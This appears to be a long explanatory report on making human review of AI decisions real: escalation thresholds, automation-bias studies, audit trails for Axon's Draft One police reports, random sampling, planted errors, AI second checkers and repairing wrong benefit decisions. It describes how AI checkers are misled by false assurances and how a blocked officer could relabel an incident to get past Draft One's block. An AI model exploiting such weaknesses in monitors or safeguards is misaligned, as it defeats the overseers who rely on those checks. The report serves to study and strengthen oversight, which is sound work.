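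The right threshold can also depend on the AI's answer. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a program that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They assumed that missing a warm day is 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and that a false alarm is three times as bad. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of "safe" is then worth reviewing when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a prediction of "too warm" only when that chance is above 33%. The same reasoning applies to VioGén, where wrongly rating a woman as low-risk can do far more harm than sending a patrol she didn't need. Spanish police would therefore have reason to review low scores on much weaker suspicion of error than high ones.

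The simple rule does not count the correct AI answers that reviewers change to wrong ones, which can outnumber the errors they catch. Yu and colleagues give the general condition that escalation improves accuracy only if reviewers are right more often than the AI on the cases they receive. Officers who are right 90% of the time would therefore improve accuracy on a group of claims where the AI is right only 60% of the time, but not on an average claim.

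The simple rule also treats each error separately, although one wrong income figure can spread to other offices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) models an AI agent whose uncorrected mistakes make later mistakes more harmful. In one illustration, the initial harm expected from an unreviewed action is four fifths of the cost of reviewing it, so no actions would be reviewed under the simple rule, compared with about 92% under the model's recommended policy. That result depends on an assumed rate at which errors spread in this way, which nobody has measured.

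### When the AI is confidently wrong

In the rule, p is the real chance of an error, which an agency doesn't know. The AI's confidence score is an estimate of p, and sometimes an estimate of something else. The misread payslip does show 11,200, so the software can correctly report high confidence in the digits while getting the period they cover wrong. Lonkar warns that accurate confidence about each piece of text does not guarantee accurate confidence about the whole document. If the council used a claimed 0.1% chance of error as p, it would accept even an irreversible refusal without review.

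A score can also be right on average but badly wrong for some people. Suppose 2,000 claims each score 99%, and 20 of them turn out to be wrong, as the score implies. Fifteen of those errors could be among 50 claims with payslips that print the year-to-date total at the top. The system would be wrong on 30% of those 50 claims and about 0.3% of the rest, even though every claim has the same score.

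A more elaborate estimate of risk may not solve this. Yu and colleagues combined six kinds of signals, including disagreement between models and how unusual the day's data were. Their estimate ranked errors slightly better than the program's own confidence did, but using it on the original river produced a higher average loss, equivalent to 0.57 reviews a day against 0.42. On ten other river stations, a separate check for unfamiliar data flagged every day for human review. That gave the lowest loss at eight stations, but only if reviewers never made a mistake and had unlimited time. An agency that met a new payslip format could likewise find that a safe rule sends reviewers more cases than they can handle.

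Very low error rates are hard to establish. By Lonkar's formula, the council would have to check about 2,100 accepted claims and find no errors before it could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.14%. It would need to check more if errors come in clusters, as they do when the software misreads one employer's payslips. Requiring human review of every irreversible refusal is therefore usually easier to defend than setting a confidence threshold. Darapaneni and colleagues also reserve some actions for human review, whatever the cost, because the law requires it.

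### When the queue exceeds the staff

Under the rule, more claims can qualify for review than officers have time to check. Suppose the council receives 1,000 claims a month, and an error would be irreversible in 100 of them. The AI is wrong on 3% of claims in each group. After its cost, a review saves an average of £280 where an error would be irreversible and £28 where it would be reversible, so every claim qualifies. Reviewing them all would take 200 hours, but the officers have 30, enough for 150 reviews.

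Yu and colleagues show that a limited budget is best spent reviewing the cases with the largest expected savings. The council should review all 100 irreversible claims and the 50 others where it has most reason to suspect an error. The remaining 850 go without careful review, even though reviewing them would cost £11,900 and prevent £35,700 in losses on average.

The council may still decline to hire anyone, because it pays only £500 of the £2,000 lost on each reversible error, to correct it, and the claimant bears the rest. Counting only its own money, the council would spend £11,900 to save about £8,900. The review is therefore worth its cost only if the council includes the claimants' losses in L.

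Darapaneni and colleagues say that an organisation with more actions than its reviewers can check must buy more capacity or accept the remaining loss. It can also avoid that choice by sending every case to the same reviewers and letting them hurry. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites evidence that patent examiners search less and grant more patents after promotions that leave them fewer hours for each application, and that the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

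Long reviews also delay the claimants waiting behind them, and *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay in the cost of review. If each twelve-minute review costs other claimants another £14 in delay, r doubles and the threshold for a reversible refusal rises from 1% to 2%.

Hiring more reviewers may only postpone the problem where AI lets people submit ever more documents. Naito calculates that if the reviewing work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the problem by 2.6 years. This is a theoretical result for places such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit any number of documents. The number of tenants who need help with rent probably limits the benefits agency's queue. Naito's remedy, a cap on the work admitted for review, would suit the agency badly because tenants kept waiting might lose their homes.

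### Answering before seeing the advice

Escalation gives a case more time, but the officer who receives it may still start from the AI's answer. Cognitive forcing designs make reviewers think before they accept advice, for example by having them record their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this approach in an influential early study, *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

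Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation and sometimes a confidence score. Others used forcing designs, which made them click to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong, participants with forcing designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. The forcing group also found the right ingredient more often (27% versus 8%).

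People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing reversed less than half of the drop. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing and immediate explanations gave almost the same accuracy. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not evidence that answering first works better than the other two.

Later results vary. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, and three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The designs worked particularly badly for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help.

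*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 US doctors worked on difficult diagnoses with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better. The AI performed well on these cases, so the trial shows little about how well doctors catch its mistakes.

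In the trial, doctors who answered first took an average of 688 seconds a case, against 631 for the others. The 57-second difference could have been chance, but without the six participants who had not followed the instructions, it grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and was statistically significant. Doctors also pasted their answers into the AI together with the case, and this seems to have shifted its supposedly independent analysis towards their own. An agency that wants two separate opinions also has to keep the officer's answer from the AI.

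A 30-second wait on each of the benefits agency's 10,000 claims would take 83 hours a month, more than its entire quick review. The agency could use forcing only for escalated claims, or ask officers to enter only the most important fact. For example, an officer who had to type the monthly income from the payslip before seeing the summary would enter 1,400 dollars, and the software could flag that its own figure was eight times higher.

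### Doctors and a failing AI

The most direct test of whether answering first helps people notice a failing system gave discouraging results. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to listen to 40 heart sound recordings each and classify them as normal or abnormal. Participants received recommendations from an AI and read that it had been 96% accurate in tests.

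The researchers had in fact set the AI's recommendations themselves. They were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none in the last block. In that block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they answered, while the other half answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation.

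Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Participants did worse than the AI alone while it was reliable and better once it had deteriorated. But from the second block onwards, their answers were less accurate than the unaided answers that half of them had given first. The unaided answers did not become significantly less accurate during the trial, although the people giving them became less confident.

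Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Participants' trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% may have led people to doubt their own judgement instead of the system's output.

In the last block, the AI was wrong on every recording, so each group's accuracy was also the rate at which it caught the AI's errors. The group that had answered first was right 52% of the time, which is about chance with two possible answers. The group that saw the AI first was right 65% of the time.

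The trial is good evidence that answering first did not help in this task, but weaker evidence that it does harm. The effect of the order differed significantly across the four blocks, but individual scores in the last block varied widely. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 12.5-point gap runs from 2 points in favour of answering first to 27 points against it. The blocks always came in the same sequence, so tiredness may have contributed, and nobody can separate the effect of the wrong advice from that of the mismatched picture. Few real systems would fall from 90% to zero within 40 cases.

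Doctors in this trial who were unsure also had little evidence to check, because they could only replay the recording of the heart sounds. An officer who disagrees with the AI about a payslip, by contrast, can reread it and find the words "year to date". Answering first may work better when the reviewer can settle the disagreement by checking the evidence.

Recording doctors' first answers may also help the hospital more than the doctor. A doctor who hears only a few recordings is left unsure whether they or the AI is right, but a hospital that stored every first answer could see its doctors disagreeing with the AI increasingly often, and investigate. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect a malfunction than doctors under time pressure.

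### Giving reasons

An agency could instead ask reviewers to justify their decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) classifies giving reasons for accepting or rejecting advice as a form of cognitive forcing. It also cites evidence that the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

If an agency asks for reasons to accept as well as to reject, which the Home Office does not, the wording matters. Officers can easily paste an answer to a general question, but they have to find the right page to state the August income and the page it appears on. If this takes 30 seconds, it takes up the same 83 hours of staff time a month as making everyone wait. There is little direct evidence on how many errors it would catch.

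### Explanations that make checking easier

AI explanations have a mixed record, and research by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) offers a reason. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. The underlying idea, as *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes it, is that people accept advice without checking when checking seems like too much work for what they might gain.

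The explanation "refused because income exceeds the limit" does not make the decision easier for the benefits officer to check. A picture of the relevant line of the payslip, next to the figure the system took from it, would let the officer see the words "year to date" in a few seconds. Lonkar recommends giving reviewers this kind of evidence, together with the rule the system used to convert the printed text into a value. This could save time overall because the officer would not have to open and search the scan. It would not help with the lease whose end date the system missed.

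Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used a simulation with official SNAP data to estimate what AI help with checking claims might be worth. From October 2027, US states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefit costs, so they have a strong reason to check claims before paying. They could rank claims by risk of error and have staff search the riskiest, or have AI flag a specific discrepancy, such as wages that don't match a payslip, for someone to check.

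Using the risk ranking alone cost about seven times as much as combining it with AI flags, but most of the important inputs to this comparison were assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects 80% of the real errors, while searching one part of a claim without a flag takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. In the escalation rule, those differences alone would cut the threshold for review by more than two thirds. The times are plausible, since experienced caseworkers in one state needed under 5 minutes to check a claim's income and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. Nobody has yet shown that AI flags let staff correct 80% of errors, although the combined approach kept its advantage under a wide range of other assumptions.

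Flags also miss some errors. The simulated AI could not detect income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file pointed to it. In the combined approach, staff who received a flagged claim checked only the flags, so any other error in that claim went uncorrected. An agency would need to send some flagged claims for a full review too.

### Confidence scores and training

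Reading the AI's confidence score takes a reviewer a second or two. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, describes one study in which showing the score improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made them worse when the AI's stated confidence was high. High confidence is the dangerous case for an agency, because a reviewer who sees "99.9% confident" beside the misread income has one more reason not to open the payslip. The agency could use the score to decide which claims to escalate without showing it to the officer who reviews them.

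Teaching people about AI in general has not reliably helped either. In the studies the scoping review covers, knowing more about AI made no difference to decisions or made them worse, and telling clinicians how well a system performed increased their trust in it. Training on a system's failures seems more promising, though it is less tested. For example, an officer who has seen the software confuse a monthly figure with a running total on three payslips knows to check for that error on the next one.

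A one-hour session for ten officers takes ten hours of staff time, far less than adding half a minute to every claim. However, the agency would have to repeat it whenever an update changed the mistakes the software makes. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend teaching reviewers to recognise their own fatigue and rotating them before their attention fades.

### Two reviewers

The most expensive measure is to have two people review the same case, as the EU's AI Act will require for some biometric matches. How the agency combines their answers matters as much as the number of people. If each officer catches 70% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 9% of errors (30% × 30%), so they catch 91% when either can stop a refusal. They catch only 49% (70% × 70%) when both must object, which is worse than one officer alone.

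The second review doubles the time, to 24 minutes at the council, and adds 21 percentage points to the catch rate. By the same rule as before, it is worth the extra £14 when the chance of an error exceeds about 0.5% for an irreversible refusal or 3.3% for a reversible one. If the AI is wrong on 3% of claims, the council should therefore have two people review irreversible refusals, but not average reversible ones.

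How much a second review helps depends on how independent it is of the first. Two officers will tend to miss the same errors if both read the same AI summary, or if the second can see that a colleague has already approved the claim. Suppose the second officer catches only a fifth of the errors the first one missed. The joint catch rate is then 76%, compared with 91% for independent reviews, and a second review of an irreversible refusal is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above 1.7%. Each officer should work from the original documents and record an answer before seeing the other's. Ideally, at least one should not see the AI's answer.

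When two reviewers disagree, someone has to decide between their answers, which takes more time. Lonkar recommends keeping both original answers alongside the final one, and recording whether the cause was a reviewer's mistake, an unclear document, an ambiguous rule or a contradiction in the document itself. Some documents don't support a single answer. If two careful officers can't tell which total on a payslip is the month's pay, a third officer probably can't either, and the agency should ask the claimant.

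## How to audit whether human review is real

To decide which claims to escalate, the benefits agency needs to know how many approved claims are wrong and how many errors its officers catch. The officers can't provide this information because they don't know what they missed. Someone has to recheck finished cases, which is possible only if the agency has kept enough of each case's record.

### What the file has to contain

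Suppose an auditor asks, three months later, why the agency refused a claimant who earned 1,400 dollars a month. The signed letter gives the wrong income and the file note gives the officer's name. To reconstruct the decision, the auditor would also need:

- the input, here the scanned payslip as the system received it;
- the version of the AI in use that day, since an update may have caused or cured the fault;
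- the first draft of the summary, label and letter, before anyone changed them;
- a list of the documents the officer opened;
- the officer's edits;
- the time the officer spent;
- the officer's reasons for approving or changing the result.

The auditor needs the first draft to tell whether the software or the officer entered 11,200 dollars, and the list of opened documents to distinguish an officer who never saw the payslip from one who read it and signed anyway. Darapaneni and colleagues would extend the trail past the decision to the action and its effects, which here would include the copy that went to the childcare agency.

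Hopkins warns that careful staff who quietly repair drafts can make a weak tool look reliable, and suggests logging each substantive correction as a near miss. Suppose 25 of the 60 errors that officers catch each month are year-to-date totals that the software misread as monthly pay. If the officers only retype the figures, their managers can't tell that anything went wrong. Recording the cause as well would show the managers that the software keeps making the same mistake. At a catch rate of 20%, they should then expect about 100 more errors of this kind among the approved claims each month.

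### Police reports without a first draft

Axon, which sells body cameras and Tasers to police forces, also sells Draft One, a program that drafts police reports from body-camera audio but doesn't use the video. An officer edits the draft, signs a statement that it is accurate and files it.

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, published an investigation based on public records and Axon's manuals. The EFF found that Draft One did not store its first draft. If a department used another company's records system, officers pasted the text into that system, and the draft was lost when they closed the window. An Axon product manager had told a panel that this was "by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for attorneys' offices.

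The log recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed for it, but not who wrote which words. EFF gave the example of a report that says someone made a threatening gesture, which the officer might have added or the AI might have inferred from the audio. A suspect may also say "yeah" only to show that they are listening, and the report may turn this into agreement. Some departments couldn't identify which reports involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't search for such reports, but the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 by searching for the disclosure it puts in each one.

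Axon has said that its safeguards make the use of AI "visible at every stage". Belanger (2025) gives the company's fuller reply in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. Axon said that its AI tool, Draft One, mirrors long-standing police practice, in which a department saves only the final report, and that an audit trail that cannot be altered records every use of the tool. It had also recently added reports showing how many drafts each officer generated.

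EFF argues that the software's version and the officer's version come from two parties and should count as two records. That seems right, because an officer who leaves a generated sentence in place is vouching for wording he or she did not write. Axon has a point about officers' own drafts, since few people would want police to store every sentence an officer typed and deleted, but here the software wrote the first draft.

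California's SB 524, now section 13663 of the Penal Code, requires a police report written partly or wholly with AI to say so and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on. The draft does not count as the officer's statement, which should make it harder for a lawyer to present the software's mistake as something the officer said.

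The original bill also required police forces to keep every interim version of a report. According to KVPR (2025), the president of PORAC, a police lobbying group, objected that short-staffed forces would have to do this and would be exposed to broad liability. The final law drops the requirement, but auditors lose little, since comparing the first draft with the signed report still shows what the officer changed overall. EFF, which supported the bill, valued the first draft because judges, defence lawyers and auditors could use it to make that comparison.

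EFF had pointed out that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply with the law. Axon has since added a setting, described in its *Draft One User Guide* (2026), that keeps the original draft. The table compares the guide and the law with the seven things an auditor needs.

| | Draft One | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Log identifies the footage, but omits what the officer typed or dictated | Department must record the footage |
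| AI version | Guide mentions no version in the log | Report must name the program |
| First draft | Kept if the department turns the setting on | Department must keep it |
| Documents opened | General user log shows evidence the officer accessed | No requirement |
| Edits | No edited versions; an auditor can compare first and final texts | Same comparison |
| Time spent | Log shows when the officer requested the draft and signed | No requirement |
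| Reasons | None, only a signed acknowledgement | None, only a signature |

Before Draft One generates a report, an officer can type or dictate details for it to include. The log shows whether the officer typed or dictated something, but not the content. If the first draft describes a man reaching for his waistband, and the auditor hears nothing about it on the recording, the auditor can't tell whether the officer supplied that detail or the AI invented it.

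The new setting is off by default. A department can also have the software delete drafts when the footage is deleted, but Axon advises against this where reports must be kept longer than the footage, as may be the case in California. Draft One blocks reports about felonies or arrests unless the department allows them, and any auditor could use the log to see when a blocked officer relabels the incident and tries again.

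### Deciding a random sample again

If the file is complete, a second officer can decide an approved claim again from the original documents, without seeing the AI's answer or the first officer's decision. If the agency picks these claims at random, the results also apply to the claims it didn't pick.

When officers spend twenty seconds on each claim, they miss 240 of the month's 300 errors, so about 2.4% of the approved records are wrong. If q is the share of wrong records and n the number that the second officer examines, then

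chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 0.024, the agency needs to check 124 claims for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At ten minutes each, that takes about 21 hours. The formula assumes that the second officer recognises every error. If they recognise only 70%, the agency needs to check 177 claims.

Finding one error proves that wrong records get through, but gives little indication of how many. A sample of 124 records would contain three wrong ones on average. If it contained none, a manager could truthfully report that the audit had found no errors, but the agency could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 2.4%, which still allows for more than 200 wrong records a month.

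A sample of 1,000 with 24 errors narrows the range to 1.6% to 3.5%, but takes 167 hours. The agency can then estimate the catch rate. If its officers corrected 60 errors that month and the sample implies they missed about 240, they caught 20% of the errors. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure is probably between 15% and 27%.

A random sample can miss a small group entirely. If 50 of the month's claims come from employees of one firm with an unusual payslip, there is a 54% chance that a sample of 124 includes none of them. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The agency would then have to weight the results, or its overall error rate would look worse than it is.

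The EDPS also objects that sampling usually finds harm only after it has happened. The agency could draw its sample before the letters go out and hold the sampled letters until the second officer has finished. That would protect the 124 people in the sample, but almost 10,000 others would still get their letters without this check.

### Planting errors

A seeded error is one the agency puts in the queue itself, so nobody has to search thousands of claims to find it. Airports use a version of this called Threat Image Projection. While a screener watches X-ray images of luggage, the software occasionally inserts a fake threat, such as a knife, and immediately tells the screener whether they caught it. The EDPS credits the unpredictable timing with keeping screeners attentive, but gives no figures on how many more real threats they find. The example is therefore better evidence that an institution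 can run such a test during live work than that the test improves the work.

Suppose the agency plants 50 errors in a month and its officers catch ten. The catch rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. A manager who had assumed a 70% catch rate would have to abandon that assumption. But the interval is too wide to show whether a training day had raised the rate from 20% to 25%. If the agency planted 200 errors and officers caught 40, the interval would narrow to between 15% and 26%.

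The agency should mix in some claims that it knows the AI got right, since an officer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It should also invent the claimants, so that a missed error doesn't send a false refusal to a real person. It should plant only a few errors, because officers would probably become more alert if there were many, and the agency would measure a catch rate that they don't reach in an ordinary month. Adding 50 errors to a queue that already contains 300 barely changes the error rate, but adding 500 would raise it from 3% to nearly 8%.

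Draft One can plant errors too. If a department turns the setting on, the software adds absurd sentences to each draft, such as one about a spy ring made up of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer deletes them. An officer who only skims the draft can catch these sentences and still miss that it attributes the victim's words to the suspect. The department also doesn't learn how often officers would catch the planted sentences if the software didn't block the report. The absurdity does make the test safe, because a realistic false statement could end up as evidence in court if the software failed to remove it.

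Some police departments don't use even this easy check. Westword (2025) reports that police in Arvada and Westminster, Colorado, had turned it off, while those in Frederick and Wheat Ridge used it. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) describes a Mother Jones investigation that found many departments trying Draft One did not disclose their use of AI, even though Axon had built in disclosure tools.

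Another optional setting makes officers change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words. Moving words counts as changing them, so an officer can pass by swapping two paragraphs. An officer with an accurate draft would have to alter it for no reason. Doctors in the Davis trial had no concerns about most of the drafts they rated, and they changed a median of 9% of the words. At least half of their notes would have fallen short of the 10% minimum.

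Even realistic seeds can include only the kinds of error the agency has thought of. If nobody has noticed that the software overlooks eviction notices on the fourth page of an attachment, the seeds won't test for that error. A random sample can turn up such a case, and the agency can then copy it into next month's seeds.

### Timing the reviewers

The agency's software already records how long each claim stays open, so comparing review times takes little work. A very short time can rule out a real review, as in ProPublica's report that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds per case. A long time is much weaker evidence that a real review took place, because the officer may have been on the phone while the claim was open.

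The agency can learn more by comparing review times across different kinds of claim than by looking at the average. An officer who spends twenty seconds on a claim whether it has one attachment or nine is probably not reading the attachments.

Records of how long officers spent on each case and which documents they opened are most useful alongside seeded errors. Suppose officers miss 40 planted errors, and the log shows that in 34 of those cases they never opened the payslip. Training them to read payslips would do little about those 34. The officers need more time, or the relevant line of the payslip on the first screen. Training might help with the other six, where the officer opened the payslip and approved the refusal anyway.

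Managers can also use a log this detailed to watch staff. If they punish quick approvals, officers will leave files open while they do something else, and the logged times will no longer show how long each review took. Officers may also warn each other about seeds if they are punished for missing them. Constant scoring could also make officers more afraid to overrule the system.

Individual scores would often be unfair as well. If ten officers share the 50 planted errors equally, each gets five. An officer who catches 20% of errors in the long run has a 33% chance of missing all five and a 26% chance of catching at least two. So among ten equally good officers, about three would catch none and about three would look better than average. The agency has good reason to report the catch rate for the whole office and to tell staff in advance that it plants errors.

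### AI as a second checker

A second AI could check every claim, which no agency could afford to pay people to do. Suppose it reads each payslip afresh and disagrees with the approved result in 440 of the 9,940 claims, including 180 of the 240 that are wrong. Officers could recheck all 440 in about 15 hours at two minutes each. The other 60 errors would be among the 9,500 claims on which both systems agreed. Only 0.6% of those claims would be wrong, so the agency would need to re-examine a random sample of 473 to have a 95% chance of finding even one error.

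Those figures are too optimistic if the two systems make the same mistakes, and a checker can also pick up mistakes from what it reads. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested the second problem with large language models looking for security flaws in code. They used 916 pairs of functions, each made up of a flawed version and a repaired one. Alongside the code, the models received notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were true, some falsely said that a missing safety check was present, and some falsely said that a check added by the repair was missing.

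False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because a model that received one tended to search for the supposedly missing check and find it. In a replication on seven further models, false assurances again shifted verdicts more than false alarms did. Accepting a false assurance is an error of commission, like approving a wrong refusal. The models disputed false assurances far less often than false alarms.

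Telling the models to be careful did not reliably fix the problem. The best instruction, which presented assurances as claims to verify, seemed to work at first but failed on new data. In a small preliminary test, a checklist made one model less accurate. It judged 10 of 30 pairs correctly without help, but only five or six when it had to work through a list of points from the analysis tool, because it declared more functions safe after finishing the list.

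Checking each note against the code in a separate step worked better. When the model was then given the list of notes that had failed the check, its accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points on 300 new pairs. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

Liu and Gao studied short pieces of C and C++ code, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to payslips, but the design lesson is still plausible for the benefits agency. Its second AI should report the monthly income from the payslip without seeing the first system's summary, because a checker that starts with a note marked "income verified" might never look at the line for August. Ordinary software can then compare the two systems' figures.

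The agency also has to decide what the officer sees. In the experiment Illingworth describes, people with an AI assistant caught fewer of another AI's mistakes than people working alone. A green tick from the second system could have the same effect on officers. It would be safer to show them only the disagreements and to keep drawing random samples from the claims on which both systems agree.

### Who checks the auditors

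An agency that runs its own audit can choose an easy sample, plant errors that are easy to catch or withhold an embarrassing result. The EDPS describes a response by the legal scholar Laux, who calls for "institutionalised distrust". The idea comes from democratic theory, in which institutions earn trust by preparing for error and self-interest instead of assuming that officials are honest and competent.

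Laux's six principles would change who audits the benefits agency and how they do it. The agency would first have to justify using the system at all. Auditors would serve limited terms or rotate, so that nobody checks the same colleagues for years. Several people or bodies would share the oversight, each with narrow powers, and claimants could challenge the agency in court. The agency would also publish how well its reviewers perform in tests and whether the oversight relies on AI.

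These are principles for designing institutions, not experimental results, and some have obvious drawbacks. A new auditor may need months to learn which employers print the year-to-date total first, and might leave soon afterwards. The EDPS also accepts that involving more people doesn't guarantee competence. Rotation probably suits the people who choose the sample and report the results better than those who re-examine the claims, who need experience with payslips.

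Draft One, Axon's AI tool for drafting police reports, illustrates why outsiders need their own access. When a Politico reporter asked for AI-drafted reports in 2024, the police department in Frederick struggled to find them. Axon, which tracked the tool's use internally, exported the data for the department. In Washington state, the King County prosecutor's office refused to accept any police narrative written with AI assistance, a refusal that is harder for a police force to ignore than a critical study.

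The first agency to publish its test results also puts itself at a disadvantage. If the benefits agency admits that its officers catch 20% of errors, it will look worse than a neighbouring agency that has never measured its rate and says only that a person checks every claim. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by making both agencies run the same test, using errors that neither agency chose.

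## How to delay, reverse and repair a wrong decision

An audit can find a wrong decision, but somebody still has to undo it for the person it harmed. How much they can undo depends on what has happened since the approval.

In an invented case, a British council pays £700 a month towards a tenant's rent. The tenant writes that they will be abroad from 5 March to 16 April, looking after a sick parent. The council's AI summarises the letter as "has moved abroad" and proposes ending the payments. An officer reads the summary on 3 March and approves the proposal. The tenant comes home on 16 April, finds the council's letter and phones the next day. By then the council has missed two payments, worth £1,400.

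### Holding the decision back

The council could have made the termination provisional until a second review, but that helps the tenant only if the rent money keeps coming in the meantime.

In 2025, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, made the mistake of stopping families' Child Benefit before reaching a final decision. It was using airline passenger data to find people who were still claiming after moving abroad. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended the payments at once, while asking claimants to prove that they lived in the UK.

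HMRC later confirmed that 59% of the claims were valid. Some claimants had cancelled a trip, and others had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home across the Irish land border. HMRC says its staff made the decisions without automated decision-making, so the episode is better evidence about delay and repair than about automation bias.

When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it gave claimants at least a month to reply before suspending payments, and a further month before a final decision. The first month costs little. Child Benefit for one child is £27.05 a week, or about £117 a month. Giving an extra month to all 9,010 claimants HMRC found ineligible in 2025 would have cost about £1.1 million if each had one child, or £1.8 million if each had two. That is 2% to 3% of the £60 million it expects to save from those enquiries.

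A month's notice sent only by post would not have been enough for the tenant, because it would have run out on 3 April, while they were still abroad. A text message might have reached them. A waiting period also protects only people who already receive help, and it leaves new applicants without help for more weeks.

Limiting the number of decisions gives an institution time to notice a mistake before repeating it. HMRC became aware of the problem around mid-October 2025, but suspended roughly 10,000 more payments between 13 October and the end of the month. When it restarted, it opened only 50 enquiries a week at first. At that pace, it would have affected 150 families in the same three weeks.

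### Approving the steps that nobody can take back

A termination consists of several actions, and the officer does not have to approve them all with one click. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes identifying in advance which of an agent's actions could be offset later, and requiring explicit authorisation for the rest. The council's officer could approve the change to the claim, then decide separately whether to write to the landlord.

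In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) argue that something can be restored exactly only if its earlier state was saved in full, whoever made the change can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version. The termination can meet all three conditions on the evening of 3 March. Once the landlord has read the council's letter, it fails the last one, however good the council's backups are. Holding outgoing letters for a few days therefore keeps the decision fully reversible during that time.

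Separate approvals can themselves become routine. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recordings of AI agents carrying out 1,209 harmless tasks and found that their rule would have required a person's approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per task. Requiring approval only for severe actions would have reduced this to 1,087 times. But this narrower rule would have paused only nine of 29 actions linked to successful attacks on the agents, whereas the fuller rule would have paused all 29. The replay could not show whether a person would then have made the right choice.

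It isn't always obvious which actions belong on the list, either. Sufi checked 148 of the paper's draft ratings of how reversible actions are, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of the resulting ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. An institution that leaves this judgement to the officer at the moment of approval should expect inconsistent answers.

### Ten places to correct

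By the time the tenant phones, the termination has spread well beyond the officer's screen.

| Who or what holds a copy | What it contains | What the repair requires |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits system | "Has moved abroad"; claim ended | Correct the fact and reopen the claim |
| Payment system | Cancelled payments | Pay £1,400 and restart |
| Council tax team | Discount ended | Restore it and send a new bill |
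| Council's debt team | Demand for February's £700, because the AI put the move in January | Cancel the demand |
| Debt collector | The same demand, plus a fee | Recall the debt and cancel the fee |
| Landlord | Letter ending the rent payments; two months of arrears | Send a correction |
| Shared fraud database | Flag for an undeclared move | Have the operator remove it |
| AI supplier | The tenant's letter and the wrong summary | Correct or delete them |
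| Nightly backups | The wrong status, in every copy since 3 March | Reapply the correction after any restore |
| Audit log | The officer's approval | Add the correction and keep the original entry |

Suppose the council restores its benefits database from the backup of 2 March. This reopens the tenant's claim but erases more than six weeks of other people's applications. Restoring only the tenant's record is safer, but it still erases a new phone number the tenant gave the council in April.

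In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on text files, restoring the saved copy erased a person's work in all eight cases where someone had edited the file after the agent. A more selective method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. When the agent's change and the later one were in different paragraphs, it removed the agent's change and kept the later one. When both were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. The files were small and the tests used only a few variations, so they don't show how often restoring a file destroys later work.

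Versioned records add dated entries instead of overwriting old ones, which makes it easier to undo one change and keep later ones. The council can use the entries up to 2 March to rebuild the record as it stood that day. It can then cancel the 3 March entry and keep the new phone number from April.

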